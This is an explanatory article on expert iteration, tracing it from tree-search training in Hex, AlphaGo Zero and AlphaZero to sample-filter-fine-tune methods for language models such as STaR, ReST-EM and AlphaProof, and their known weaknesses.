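# Expert iteration, from board games to language-model training

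## What is expert iteration, and what did it achieve in board games?

Expert iteration (ExIt) trains a neural network by alternating two steps. A slow procedure, such as a tree search through possible moves, finds better answers than the network gives unaided, and the network is then trained to imitate them. Because the network guides the search, improving the network also improves the search, so each cycle can start from a higher level. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on the board game Hex. The AI company DeepMind independently used the same loop in AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. Developers of language models later replaced the tree search with sampling repeatedly and checking the answers. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano saw AlphaGo Zero as an example of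 the pattern behind his own proposal, iterated amplification.

### Background and precursors

A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. In a board game, it is usually a neural network that takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error. The system acts, receives a reward, and adjusts its policy to make the actions that earned more reward more likely. The reward in a board game normally comes only at the end, as a win or a loss, so the result of a fifty-move game doesn't show which move lost it.

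Imitation learning avoids this problem. An expert names a good action in every position, and the policy learns to predict the expert's choice, much as an image classifier learns to predict labels. When the expert is a slower or stronger machine system, this is usually called distillation. Imitation learning requires an existing expert, however, and the policy is seldom better than the expert it copies. ExIt keeps the imitation but improves the expert between rounds.

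Expert iteration (ExIt) shares its alternating structure with policy iteration, an older, classical procedure in reinforcement learning. Policy iteration repeatedly estimates how well the current policy does from each position, then changes the policy to prefer the actions with the best estimates. Anthony and colleagues point out that ExIt becomes a version of policy iteration if the expert is a plain Monte Carlo search, which estimates how good moves are by playing out games and averaging the results.

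A second precursor of expert iteration is DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* to address a problem with imitation. A learner's first mistake can take it into situations the expert never visited, where it has had no training and errs again. A policy that errs with probability ε in the expert's situations can therefore make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps, or ten mistakes over a hundred steps if ε is one in a thousand. DAgger lets the learner act, records the situations it reaches, asks the expert what to do in each, adds the answers to all the earlier data and retrains. The error bound then grows in proportion to T instead of T², provided that the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes.

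The closest precursor to expert iteration, *Deep Learning for Real-Time Atari Game Play Using Offline Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2014), trained a network to imitate a tree-search planner on seven Atari games. The planner took seconds to choose each action and could read the game's state from the emulator. The network saw only the screen, but it could choose an action in a ten-thousandth of a second. In one variant, a special case of DAgger, the partly trained network played and the planner supplied the action it would have chosen in each situation that arose. That network beat DQN, then the best real-time player, on six of the seven games, but it fell well short of the planner. It scored 670 points against the planner's 2,354 on Space Invaders, and 215 against 406 on Breakout. The planner never improved, because it didn't use anything the network learned.

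### The loop, step by step

In ExIt the slow searcher is the expert and the fast network is the apprentice. One round runs as follows.

1. The latest apprentice plays games against itself, and the program collects positions from them.
2. In each position the expert runs its search and returns a target for imitation, for instance the move it prefers.
3. A new apprentice trains on these pairs of position and target.
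4. The new apprentice goes into the search, which makes a new expert for the next round.

The second step takes most of the running time, since a search is orders of magnitude slower than the network evaluations in training. That work is easy to split across many machines. In the batch form of the algorithm, each round discards the data from earlier rounds. The online form keeps old data, so it can generate fewer expert moves per round and rebuild the expert more often. If the fourth step is removed from the online form, so that the expert never changes, the algorithm becomes DAgger.

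Anthony and colleagues explain why expert iteration should work by analogy with dual-process theory, which divides human thought into fast intuition and slow reasoning. Their companion post, *Learning From Scratch by Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning*, compares the expert to a chess player with hours to think and the apprentice to the same player in a blitz game. Studying a position slowly improves the player's instincts for the next fast game, and those instincts make later study more productive.

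Learning speed depends on how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice it is built from, and on how much of that gap the new apprentice closes. The gap caps what a round can gain. Suppose an apprentice has a rating of 1,000 on the Elo scale, the chess rating system in which a 400-point lead predicts about ten wins for every loss. Search raises that to 1,400, and the retrained apprentice reaches 1,300 without search. The round has gained 300 of a possible 400 points. If search barely improves on the apprentice, even perfect imitation gains little, and a much stronger expert helps little if the network cannot learn from it. The Atari network had trouble imitating its expert. Improving the expert and training the apprentice also compete for computing time, since searching each position more deeply means fewer positions to train on.

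### How the search uses the network

The expert in the Hex experiments was Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which simulates many continuations and spends more simulations on the moves that look better. It keeps a tree with the current position at the root. Each simulation starts there and moves down the tree, using a formula to pick a move at each node. When it reaches a position that isn't in the tree, it adds that position as a node, then plays random moves to the end of the game. For every move a made from a position s along the path, the search then adds one to the visit count, n(s, a), and adds the game's result to the running total, r(s, a). After the last simulation, the program plays the root move with the most visits.

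The standard formula for picking moves inside the tree is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds for trees:

UCT(s, a) = r(s, a) / n(s, a) + c · √( log n(s) / n(s, a) )

The first term is the move's average result so far. The second is large for moves with few visits, so the search keeps coming back to moves it has neglected, and the constant c sets how strongly. ExIt adds a bonus from the apprentice's policy π:

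UCT(s, a) + w · π(a|s) / (n(s, a) + 1)

Anthony and colleagues found that w = 100 worked well. If the apprentice network gives a move a probability of 0.5, the bonus is 5 after nine visits, 0.5 after ninety-nine and 0.005 after 9,999. Average results lie between 0 and 1 if a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, so the bonus dominates early in the search and has almost no effect by the end. The search can therefore settle on a different move from the one the network rated highest.

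### What the apprentice should copy

The obvious training target is the move that the search finally plays, which Guo and colleagues used for their best networks. Anthony and colleagues call this the chosen-action target and propose another, the tree-policy target, which is the distribution of the search's visits across moves at the root.

Suppose 10,000 simulations split 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 over moves A, B and C. The chosen-action target is simply A. The tree-policy target is 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Now take two apprentices that both give A a probability of 0.6, where one gives B 0.3 and C 0.1 and the other has B and C the wrong way round. The chosen-action loss is −log π(A), which comes to 0.51 for both of them. The tree-policy loss weights the logarithm of each move's probability by that move's share of the visits:

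Loss = − Σ [ n(s, a) / n(s) ] · log π(a|s)

This comes to 0.90 for the first apprentice and 1.12 for the second. If the search divides its visits almost evenly between two moves of similar strength, the tree-policy target penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the wrong one, so the network can be more accurate in positions where the choice matters. In ExIt, the apprentice's probability for every move also matters because the next search will use it, even for moves that the present expert would never play.

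In a test on 100,000 positions, the network with tree-policy targets was 50 ± 13 Elo stronger than the one with chosen-action targets. That is a modest edge, about 57 wins in 100, but tree-policy targets need no extra computation because the search already counts the visits. Three more batches of 100,000 positions, collected with DAgger, added 120 Elo. The final network, choosing moves without search, matched the 10,000-simulation MCTS it had learned from, winning 87 of 162 games of Hex.

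### The Hex experiments

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a hexagonal grid. Black tries to connect the north and south edges, White tries to connect the east and west, and a draw is impossible. Like Go, the game has many legal moves and requires long-term planning, but its rules are simpler and simulations take little compute. Anthony and colleagues used a 9×9 board throughout, smaller than the 11×11 and 13×13 boards used in tournaments.

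Adding a policy bonus from the trained network to MCTS let it win 97% of its games against plain MCTS. The network made each search take about twice as long, but the extra time explains little of the improvement, because plain MCTS with twice the usual number of simulations won only 56% of its games against plain MCTS with the usual number.

The next experiment compared ExIt with REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that makes the moves of won games more likely and those of lost games less likely. The version of REINFORCE came from the original AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. Both methods started from the best imitation network and trained the same architecture. Averaged over five runs, ExIt reached stronger policies sooner. It improved in every round, with little difference between runs, and its online form clearly beat the batch form.

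The paper's explanation is that a policy learning from self-play alone only has to beat its current self, and can overfit to that opponent's weaknesses. A move chosen by tree search has already held up against many different replies. The comparison leaves out some of the computation ExIt used, because the plot's time axis counts network evaluations and the random playouts in ExIt's search use none.

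Adding a value network improved ExIt further. This network estimates the chance of winning from a position, so the search relies less on random playouts. Training one without severe overfitting takes more than 100,000 independent game results. Generating that many games with the expert would have taken too much computation, so the team used games played by the apprentice, which take far less. ExIt with both policy and value networks clearly outperformed ExIt with a policy network alone, over a run that produced about 7.4 million more expert moves. By then, later apprentices were comfortably beating experts from earlier in training, a result that a fixed expert could not easily have produced.

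The last test was against MoHex, a program whose versions had won every Computer Games Olympiad tournament in Hex since 2009. MoHex contains a hand-built theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves. ExIt had learned from nothing but the rules. With 10,000 simulations a move, ExIt won

- 75.3% of games against MoHex 1.0 on its default settings, also with 10,000 simulations a move;
- 59.3% against MoHex 1.0 with 100,000 simulations;
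- 55.6% against MoHex 1.0 with four seconds a move and its parallel endgame solver switched on.

The second match had 162 games. If the third was as long, chance could have produced its score between equal players. The opponent was MoHex 1.0, although an early version of the ExIt paper mistakenly named MoHex 2.0, an error Anthony and colleagues later corrected. MoHex 2.0 was stronger, by about 250 Elo on an 11×11 board and usually a little less on smaller ones, but it had no public installation procedure. A 75.3% score corresponds to a lead of roughly 190 Elo, so MoHex 2.0 may well have been better than ExIt at equal simulations. Anthony and colleagues claim only that ExIt was competitive with the state of the art. Its training curves were still rising when training ended.

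### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

ExIt and AlphaGo Zero were developed independently. DeepMind submitted its AlphaGo Zero paper to *Nature* before the first version of the ExIt paper, which used only policy networks, came out in May 2017. *Nature* published AlphaGo Zero that October. Anthony and colleagues had developed their value networks by then but published them later.

AlphaGo Zero started from random play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero*, the announcement of the *Nature* results, that after three days of training the program won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. After 40 days it was also stronger than AlphaGo Master, the version that had beaten the world number one, Ke Jie. According to Plaat's (2026) textbook *Learning to Play*, the program played 4.9 million games against itself during the three-day run, with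 1,600 simulations for each move. It overtook the Lee Sedol version after 36 hours.

AlphaGo Zero uses the same loop as ExIt did in Hex, including the tree-policy targets, but Anthony and colleagues list several differences. Many of them arise because AlphaGo Zero used approximately 100,000 times more computation in training. This allowed it to train its value estimates on the results of games that the expert played, whereas ExIt used the apprentice's games. AlphaGo Zero's network was also much larger, and its search relied on the value estimate instead of random playouts.

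Another difference lies in how the two searches explore. Plaat writes AlphaGo Zero's selection formula as

r(s, a) / n(s, a) + C · π(a|s) · √n(s) / (1 + n(s, a))

Here the network's probability multiplies the whole exploration term. A move that the network rates near zero gets almost no exploration, the search may never try it, and the next apprentice then learns to ignore it too. In ExIt the ordinary UCT term stands apart from the network's bonus and guarantees every root move at least one try. DeepMind's answer was to add noise at the root, by a formula that appears in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026):

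P(s, a) = (1 − ε) · p(a) + ε · η(a)

The p(a) are the network's probabilities, and the η(a) are random positive numbers that add up to one, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution. With ε at 0.25, the random numbers get a quarter of the weight. Anthony and colleagues did not try adding this noise, and say they do not know if it would have helped in Hex.

AlphaGo Zero also tested each new network before using it. The new network played 400 games against the current one and replaced it in generating training games only if it won at least 55% of them. This protects the loop against a bad round of training. The Hex team did not run such matches because they would have taken too much computation relative to the training itself, and the team's runs improved steadily without them.

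AlphaGo Zero still benefited from search after training. Plaat puts the benefit at around 2,000 Elo over the network alone, a gap at which the network without search would be expected to win about one game in 100,000. So even this apprentice never came close to matching its expert. Plaat adds that other groups have found the results hard to reproduce, because there are many published settings and the reasons for them are not always clear.

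*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) presented AlphaZero, which dropped the 55% test and continually updated a single network. It reached superhuman play in chess, shogi and Go within 24 hours of training for each. In 100-game matches, it lost no games to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo, and it beat a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40.

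For years every program at this level in Go used search in its training loop, so it was unclear whether search was necessary. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (Liu and Wang, 2026) describes QZero, a program trained without search. It learned from its own games by estimating the value of each move directly, and after five months on seven graphics processors it played at about the level of AlphaGo. A program can therefore learn to play Go well without an expert to imitate. However, AlphaGo was much weaker than AlphaGo Zero, and the amounts of hardware differ too much for a fair comparison of the methods. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate its games, while QZero used a single graphics card for the same task.

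## How is expert iteration used to train language models?

A language model is also a policy. Given a question, it assigns a probability to every possible answer, one word or fragment of a word (a token) at a time. To train it by expert iteration, developers replace winning and losing with a verifier, which determines whether an answer counts as correct. The verifier can be an answer key, a set of unit tests for a program, or software that checks mathematical proofs. Systems that prove theorems usually keep some form of search. Most other methods replace search with a sample-filter-fine-tune loop, in which the model samples answers, the verifier discards the wrong ones, and the model trains on the rest.

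### Theorem proving

Theorem proving is the closest of these uses to a board game. Proof assistants such as Metamath and Lean check every step of a proof written in their formal language, so whether a proof is correct is as definite as the result of a Go game. *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out two differences that make training harder. A prover can write any mathematical expression as part of its next step, so it has infinitely many possible moves. It also has no opponent. In self-play the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, but a theorem can be too hard to prove, in which case the learner learns nothing from the attempt.

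Polu and Sutskever (2020), in *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, handled the infinite choice of steps by having a language model suggest them. For each statement still to be proved, their prover, GPT-f, sampled 32 candidate steps and discarded those that broke Metamath's rules. Each valid step replaced the statement with simpler ones. After searching for proofs of all the training theorems, they added the proofs GPT-f had found to the human-written ones and retrained the model. They also trained it to predict whether a statement could be proved, and used that prediction to guide the next search.

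After two rounds of expert iteration, the 700-million-parameter GPT-f model proved 47.2% of the validation theorems, up from 42.6%. Retraining on the new proofs alone raised the share only to 43.2%, so most of the gain came from the better-guided search. With a larger search budget, GPT-f proved 56.2% of the test theorems, compared with 21.2% for the best earlier system. Expert iteration explains only a small part of that lead. Pretraining on web text and mathematics had already added 11 percentage points before the first round.

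Polu and colleagues then made up for the lack of an opponent by giving the prover a large set of statements of varied difficulty, without proofs. The prover worked upwards from the ones it could already prove. In the clearest test, a program generated 5,600 inequalities at seven levels of difficulty, and the model started with proofs of 100 easy ones. After repeated rounds of search and retraining, the model proved six of the 800 inequalities at the hardest level, whereas repeated searches without retraining proved none of them.

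On theorems from Lean's main library, eight rounds of expert iteration raised the success rate of a single attempt from 56.3% to 62.6%. Polu and colleagues also found that expert iteration proved more theorems than search alone for the same amount of computation, although they extrapolated the search-only results to make this comparison. The model improved less on the test half of miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, where its score with 64 attempts per problem rose from 33.6% to 36.6%. The full run took about 2,000 GPU-days.

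AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, used the same idea on a far larger scale. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) describe in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* how a language model translated about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were unfaithful, but this did little harm because AlphaProof tries to prove or disprove each statement as written. Its network proposes steps and estimates how many remain, and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero explores them. The network then trains only on the proofs and disproofs that the search finds. Over time, AlphaProof needed less search. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations each, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far more simulations.

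For the hardest problems AlphaProof also trains at test time. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalizations, and AlphaProof runs its training loop on those. On past IMO problems other than geometry, it solved

- 33.2% with two minutes of search on one of Google's AI chips;
- 43.7% with 12 chip-hours of search;
- 58.3% with 500 chip-days of test-time training per problem.

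At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, taking two to three days on each. A separate system solved the geometry problem, and together they scored 28 out of 42 points, a silver-medal result one point short of gold. AlphaProof also solved 96.3% of a corrected version of miniF2F with two minutes of search. By late 2026, AI systems were proving open conjectures in research mathematics.

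### STaR: learning from one's own reasoning

Few everyday questions can be checked with a proof checker, but many have a known final answer. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used such answers to teach a model to reason in writing. The method, called Self-Taught Reasoner, needs a pretrained model, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten examples that also include a rationale (the reasoning written before the final answer). Each round works as follows.

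1. The model reads the examples, then writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
2. Where the answer was wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer marked in the prompt. Zelikman and colleagues call this rationalization.
3. The program keeps every rationale that ends in the correct answer. It removes the hints from the prompts, so the model will train as if it had found the reasoning unaided.
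4. The program fine-tunes the original pretrained model on these rationales, and the resulting model starts the next round.

Restarting from the original model in the fourth step is meant to prevent overfitting. Progress still carries over between rounds because a better model writes the next set of rationales.

Rationalization keeps the loop from stalling. Without it, a question that the model always gets wrong never enters the training data. For example, one question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. Once the model is told that the answer is "grocery cart", it only has to explain why, which is easier than choosing among five options and explaining the choice.

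The main test used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on the multiple-choice benchmark CommonsenseQA. GPT-J scored 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers, 68.8% with STaR but no rationalization, and 72.5% with STaR and rationalization. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, STaR raised GPT-J's score from 5.8% to 10.1%, and rationalization added only 0.6 points. The hints yielded usable rationales for just 0.5% of the GSM8K training questions.

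Zelikman and colleagues cite ExIt as an inspiration, but STaR's expert is much simpler than a tree search. It is the model itself plus an answer key that never improves. The model must be able to solve some problems at the start. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

*V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) extends STaR by also using the wrong solutions that STaR throws away. It trains a second model on both right and wrong solutions to tell them apart. At test time, this model picks the best of many candidate answers, which raised accuracy by 4 to 17 percentage points over earlier methods on math and programming tests.

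*Quiet-STaR* (Zelikman, Harik and colleagues, 2024) trains a model on ordinary web text instead of questions and answers. The model writes a short rationale after every token, and training rewards the rationales that help it predict the text that follows. This raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, without training on either benchmark.

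### ReST-EM and the mathematics of filtering

ReST-EM, which Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Beyond Human Data*, drops the hints and instead samples many answers to each problem. It simplifies Gulcehre and colleagues' earlier method, Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), which uses graded rewards. After each batch of sampling, ReST fine-tunes several times, each time raising the reward an answer needs to stay in the data. ReST also mixes in human-written answers and continues training the previous round's model. ReST-EM only grades answers as right or wrong, so a rising threshold would make no difference. It trains only on the model's own answers and, like STaR, restarts from the base model each round. Restarting and continuing gave similar results on the programming benchmark APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval, a programming test that the model had not trained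 for.

The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the model gives answer y to question x, and let r(x, y) be 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if not. The chance of a correct answer is then the sum of r(x, y) · p(y|x) over all answers. Training should raise this sum, but nobody can list every possible answer. EM instead raises a lower bound on its logarithm, which holds for any distribution q over answers:

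log Σ r(x, y) · p(y|x) ≥ Σ q(y|x) · log r(x, y) − KL(q ‖ p)

KL(q ‖ p) measures how far q is from the model's own distribution, and is zero when they are the same. The expectation step picks the q that makes the right-hand side as large as possible:

q(y|x) ∝ r(x, y) · p(y|x)

This q gives wrong answers zero probability and scales up the probabilities of the correct ones to sum to one. Sampling from the model and discarding wrong answers produces samples from q. The maximization step then fits the model to q by raising Σ q(y|x) · log p(y|x), which is ordinary fine-tuning on the correct answers that were sampled. If both steps are exact, the bound never falls from one round to the next.

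In expert iteration terms, q is the expert and the fine-tuned model is the apprentice. Filtering makes q a limited expert, because a correct answer that is three times as likely as another under the model is still three times as likely under q. A tree search can change that ratio because it compares moves by where they lead.

Suppose a model answers one problem correctly with sound reasoning 10% of the time, correctly with faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and wrongly 80% of the time. The verifier checks only the final answer. If it removes every wrong answer and the model fits the remaining samples perfectly, the proportions become 50%, 50% and 0%. Accuracy rises from 20% to 100%, but half of the correct answers still rest on faulty reasoning. A second round on the same problem changes nothing, because the verifier now accepts every answer.

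Any benefit from further rounds must therefore come from something this example leaves out. Learning to solve one problem can make another solvable, as happened with the generated inequalities. Fitting is also imperfect, so one round may leave some wrong answers for the next to remove. Finally, a finite sample can miss rare solutions. If a model finds a solution 1% of the time, 32 samples have about a 27% chance of including it. If training on other problems raises the rate to 5%, the chance in the next round is 81%.

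### How much do more rounds help?

Singh and colleagues tested this on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, with PaLM 2-L, a large Google model. In each round the model sampled 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems, and the team kept at most 10 correct ones per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the training data. After three rounds the model solved 41.9% of the test problems, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. The extra rounds therefore helped by only 1.6 points, and the team lacked the resources to repeat runs and measure how much results vary by chance. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave slightly worse results than training on 2,000.

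The second round of training on APPS made the model worse on both APPS and HumanEval. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, so Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting. APPS has only 2,342 training problems, less than a third as many as MATH.

The model's own solutions were also better training material than human ones. The team fine-tuned one copy of the model on a human-written solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions, and another copy on a model-written solution to each. The second copy scored higher. Singh and colleagues suggest this is because model-written solutions are closer to what the model would write itself.

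### Related methods

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) is a single round of the expert iteration loop. The model first trains on human solutions, then samples many of its own, and trains again on the human solutions plus its correct ones. *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2023), which introduced RFT, attributes the method's benefit to variety among the correct solutions to each problem, which may use different equations or take the steps in a different order.

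The term "expert iteration" is now also used for distillation from another model. *Teaching LLMs According to Their Aptitude* (2025) describes a version in which a teacher model such as GPT-4 writes the samples. Training the student in this way does not improve the teacher. Distillation can still be the better choice when a stronger model is available. For example, the smaller PaLM 2-S improved more from training on PaLM 2-L's solutions to MATH problems than from training on its own.

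Best-of-n distillation suits tasks where some correct answers are better than others. The model samples n answers, a scoring rule picks the best, and the model trains to produce an answer of that quality in one attempt. Reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) does this in small batches, updating the model after each one.

| Method | What the model trains on | Where training starts | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
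| STaR | Correct rationales, some written with a hint | Original model | Until accuracy levels off |
| ReST | Answers above a rising reward threshold, plus human answers | Previous round's model | Several |
| ReST-EM | Up to 10 correct answers per problem | Original model | A few |
| RFT | Varied correct answers, plus human answers | Does not apply | One |
| RAFT | The highest-scoring answer to each prompt | Current model | Many small batches |

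Developers still disagree about which model each round of training should start from. *AdaSTaR* (2025) lists V-STaR among the methods that return to the original model each round, and lists four methods from 2024 and 2025 that keep training the latest model.

### Recent uses

AlphaProof's developers used a STaR-like loop to train the model that translates problems into Lean. The model produced many translations of problems that experts had already translated by hand. AlphaProof, itself a trained system, served as the verifier, and the developers kept the translations it could prove equivalent to the expert's version. Together with earlier synthetic data, these translations expanded a seed set of about 2,500 examples to roughly 70,000.

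*ProofOptimizer* (Gu, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) applied expert iteration to shortening proofs. AI provers often write proofs that are correct but very long, including one of 4,357 lines for a single problem from the 2025 IMO. A 7-billion-parameter model proposed four shorter versions of each of 145,000 machine-written proofs. Lean checked them, and the shortest correct version became a training example if it cut the length by at least 20%. The next round started from the shortened proofs, so the starting material improved along with the model.

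On a set of miniF2F proofs, the average reduction in proof length from a single attempt rose from 17.6% before training to 33.4%, 45.1% and 49.0% after the first, second and third rounds, with a smaller gain each time. The gains were much smaller on PutnamBench, a set of university-level competition problems, where the reduction rose only from 3.9% to 8.2%. The PutnamBench proofs were more than four times as long on average.

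Newer work often uses the loop to prepare a model for policy-gradient training, which adjusts the model directly according to reward. In *AUXSPEC*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write formal specifications, which state precisely in Lean what a program should do. The verifier combined Lean's compiler, test cases and judgments by other language models. Three rounds of expert iteration, each restarting from the base model, expanded the training set to 19,500 examples. The team fine-tuned two models on this set and then applied policy-gradient training.

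The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt 4.5% of the time before training, 18.7% after fine-tuning and 65.7% after the policy-gradient stage. It is hard to tell how much expert iteration contributed to the first gain, because about three-quarters of the examples concern problems for which other, stronger models had already written specifications. For the policy-gradient stage, Wang and colleagues designed a reward that gives partial credit, because the fine-tuned model still failed so often that a pass-or-fail reward would have given it little to learn from.

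## Where does the loop fail, and does policy-gradient training do better?

The sample-filter-fine-tune loop has three main weaknesses. It learns nothing from problems the model can't solve, it trains on some faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, and it can make the model's answers too similar. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO can use the same verifier but also learn from wrong answers. In four comparisons published between 2024 and 2026, they clearly beat expert iteration in two and finished within about two percentage points of it in the other two.

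### Plateaus

Problems the model never solves add nothing to the training data, which is why STaR could not get started with GPT-2. Zelikman and colleagues found that a stronger model also stops improving once it solves no new training problems.

Their arithmetic experiment shows how progress depends on what the model can already do. GPT-J had to add two numbers of up to five digits, writing out each step, and at first it got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. Without hints, it generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had mastered sums one digit shorter. With hints, its accuracy on two-digit sums rose to 32% after one round, and it learned several lengths at once.

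Hard problems get little weight even when the model sometimes solves them. A problem with a 90% success rate yields 18 times as many correct samples as one with a 5% rate. *Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) applied RFT to 100 problems, 34 of which were hard for the model. Those 34 supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training examples. Capping the number of solutions per problem, as ReST-EM does, reduces this imbalance but doesn't help with problems that have no correct samples.

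### Tree search as a remedy

Sampling more answers helps only with problems that the model sometimes solves already. Tree search can go further because it drops unpromising lines of reasoning early and explores better ones instead. It needs a value function to estimate how likely an unfinished answer is to end up correct.

In *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (2023), Feng, Wan and colleagues trained such a value function and adapted AlphaZero's loop. The model searches for solutions to the training questions and trains on the correct ones, while the value function trains on both correct and incorrect ones. Earlier systems had asked a language model to rate partial answers and searched at most 10 steps deep. The new system searched up to 64 steps deep and outperformed the earlier ones on tasks ranging from math problems to chess endgames.

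If each branch of the search tree is a sentence, the search can choose only among the few sentences the model proposes, which numbered at most six per step on GSM8K. Using a single token per branch misses fewer options but makes the tree much deeper.

In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) taught a model to carry out the search itself, in writing. The task was Countdown, in which a player combines numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. For example, a player given 2, 3, 5 and 7 can reach 24 with 3 × 7 + 5 − 2. They trained the model on 500,000 written records of searches by simple programs, including dead ends and backtracking. Only 57% of these searches found a solution.

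A 250-million-parameter model trained on these records solved 51.3% of new problems, while the same model trained on perfect solutions to all 500,000 problems solved 25.7%. The team then trained the search model further, using STaR in one version and a reinforcement-learning method with a value network in another. These models solved 36% of previously unsolved problems, including some that none of the original programs could solve.

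A follow-up, *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024), turns failed searches into training examples, as STaR's hints do with failed problems. Where a search got stuck, a program inserts the next step of the best solution, and the model continues from there.

DeepSeek tried tree search while developing its reasoning model R1, but abandoned it. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the team prompted the model to tag its reasoning steps and ran MCTS over them, guided by a pre-trained value model. One obstacle was the number of possible continuations, which is far larger than in chess and grows exponentially with length. The second obstacle was the value model, which guides every step of the search. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a reconstruction of the project's history, adds that such a model is hard to train. The team concluded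 that search can improve a finished model's answers, but that using a model's own searches to keep improving it remains a major challenge.

Later work suggests that these obstacles can be overcome. *DeepSearch* (2025) added MCTS to reinforcement learning to get past plateaus. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 62.95% on math benchmarks, a record for that size at the time, and training took 5.7 times fewer GPU-hours. AlphaProof also succeeded with tree search, though it avoided part of DeepSeek's difficulty because Lean defines what a step is and rejects invalid ones.

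### False positives

A verifier that checks only the final answer will accept some false positives, which are correct answers reached by bad reasoning. This happens more often when a question has fewer possible answers. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 20% of questions and guesses at random on the rest. On yes/no questions, half of the guesses are right, so 40% of all its answers are correct by luck and 20% by sound reasoning. Two-thirds of the rationales that pass the filter are therefore bad. That share falls to 44% with five options and is close to zero when there are very many possible answers. Zelikman and colleagues describe the same problem and leave open how to filter out bad reasoning on questions with few possible answers.

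Attempts to get past plateaus can produce more false positives, which are correct answers reached through wrong reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues tried sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, as an alternative to hints. This produced many more false positives, and in arithmetic the written steps degenerated into nonsense. Singh and colleagues found in early tests that hints substantially increased false positives, so ReST-EM samples repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7 instead. Each team rejected the method the other used, but they tested different models and tasks.

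False positives don't necessarily ruin the training. Zelikman and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to compare rationales from before and after STaR for CommonsenseQA questions that the model had answered correctly both times. The workers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationales higher, so the reasoning had improved, or at least become more convincing.

A process reward model, which scores each step of the reasoning, may help. DeepSeek also tried this, but found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and judged the benefits too small for the extra computation. Proof checkers avoid the problem, but they only work on formal proofs.

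### Loss of diversity

Training only on successes tends to lower a policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its options. Each solution in the training data becomes more likely, so the next round samples it more often, while solutions the model did not sample become less likely. A model with low entropy keeps writing the same few solutions and seldom finds new ones.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO with RAFT++, a refinement of RAFT that also trains only on correct answers. RAFT++ improved faster at first, but its entropy also fell much faster. Its progress slowed after about 100 iterations, and GRPO eventually overtook it. RAFT++ limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and raising the limit on increases from 20% to 28% kept the entropy steadier and improved the later results.

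Losing variety in a model's answers can lower pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Zhu and colleagues (2025), whose work Chaudhry summarizes, found that only rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered pass@k for larger k. They also found that only penalizing wrong answers often matched GRPO.

Pass@k rose in other experiments. ReST-EM improved PaLM 2-L's pass@k at every k that Singh and colleagues tested, usually by the most at k = 1. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024) found that expert iteration reached a pass@96 of 80%, compared with 72% for a model fine-tuned on human solutions. Half of that gap reflects a weak baseline, because fine-tuning for half as long gave 76%.

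Restarting from the base model may explain part of the difference. ReST-EM and the loop of Havrilla and colleagues do this each round, while RAFT++ keeps training the same model, so it can lose more variety each round. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) found some support for this. They trained models from scratch on solutions in several formats, such as Python code and plain English. PPO soon made a model write almost all its answers in one format, while expert iteration with restarts changed the mix of formats only slightly.

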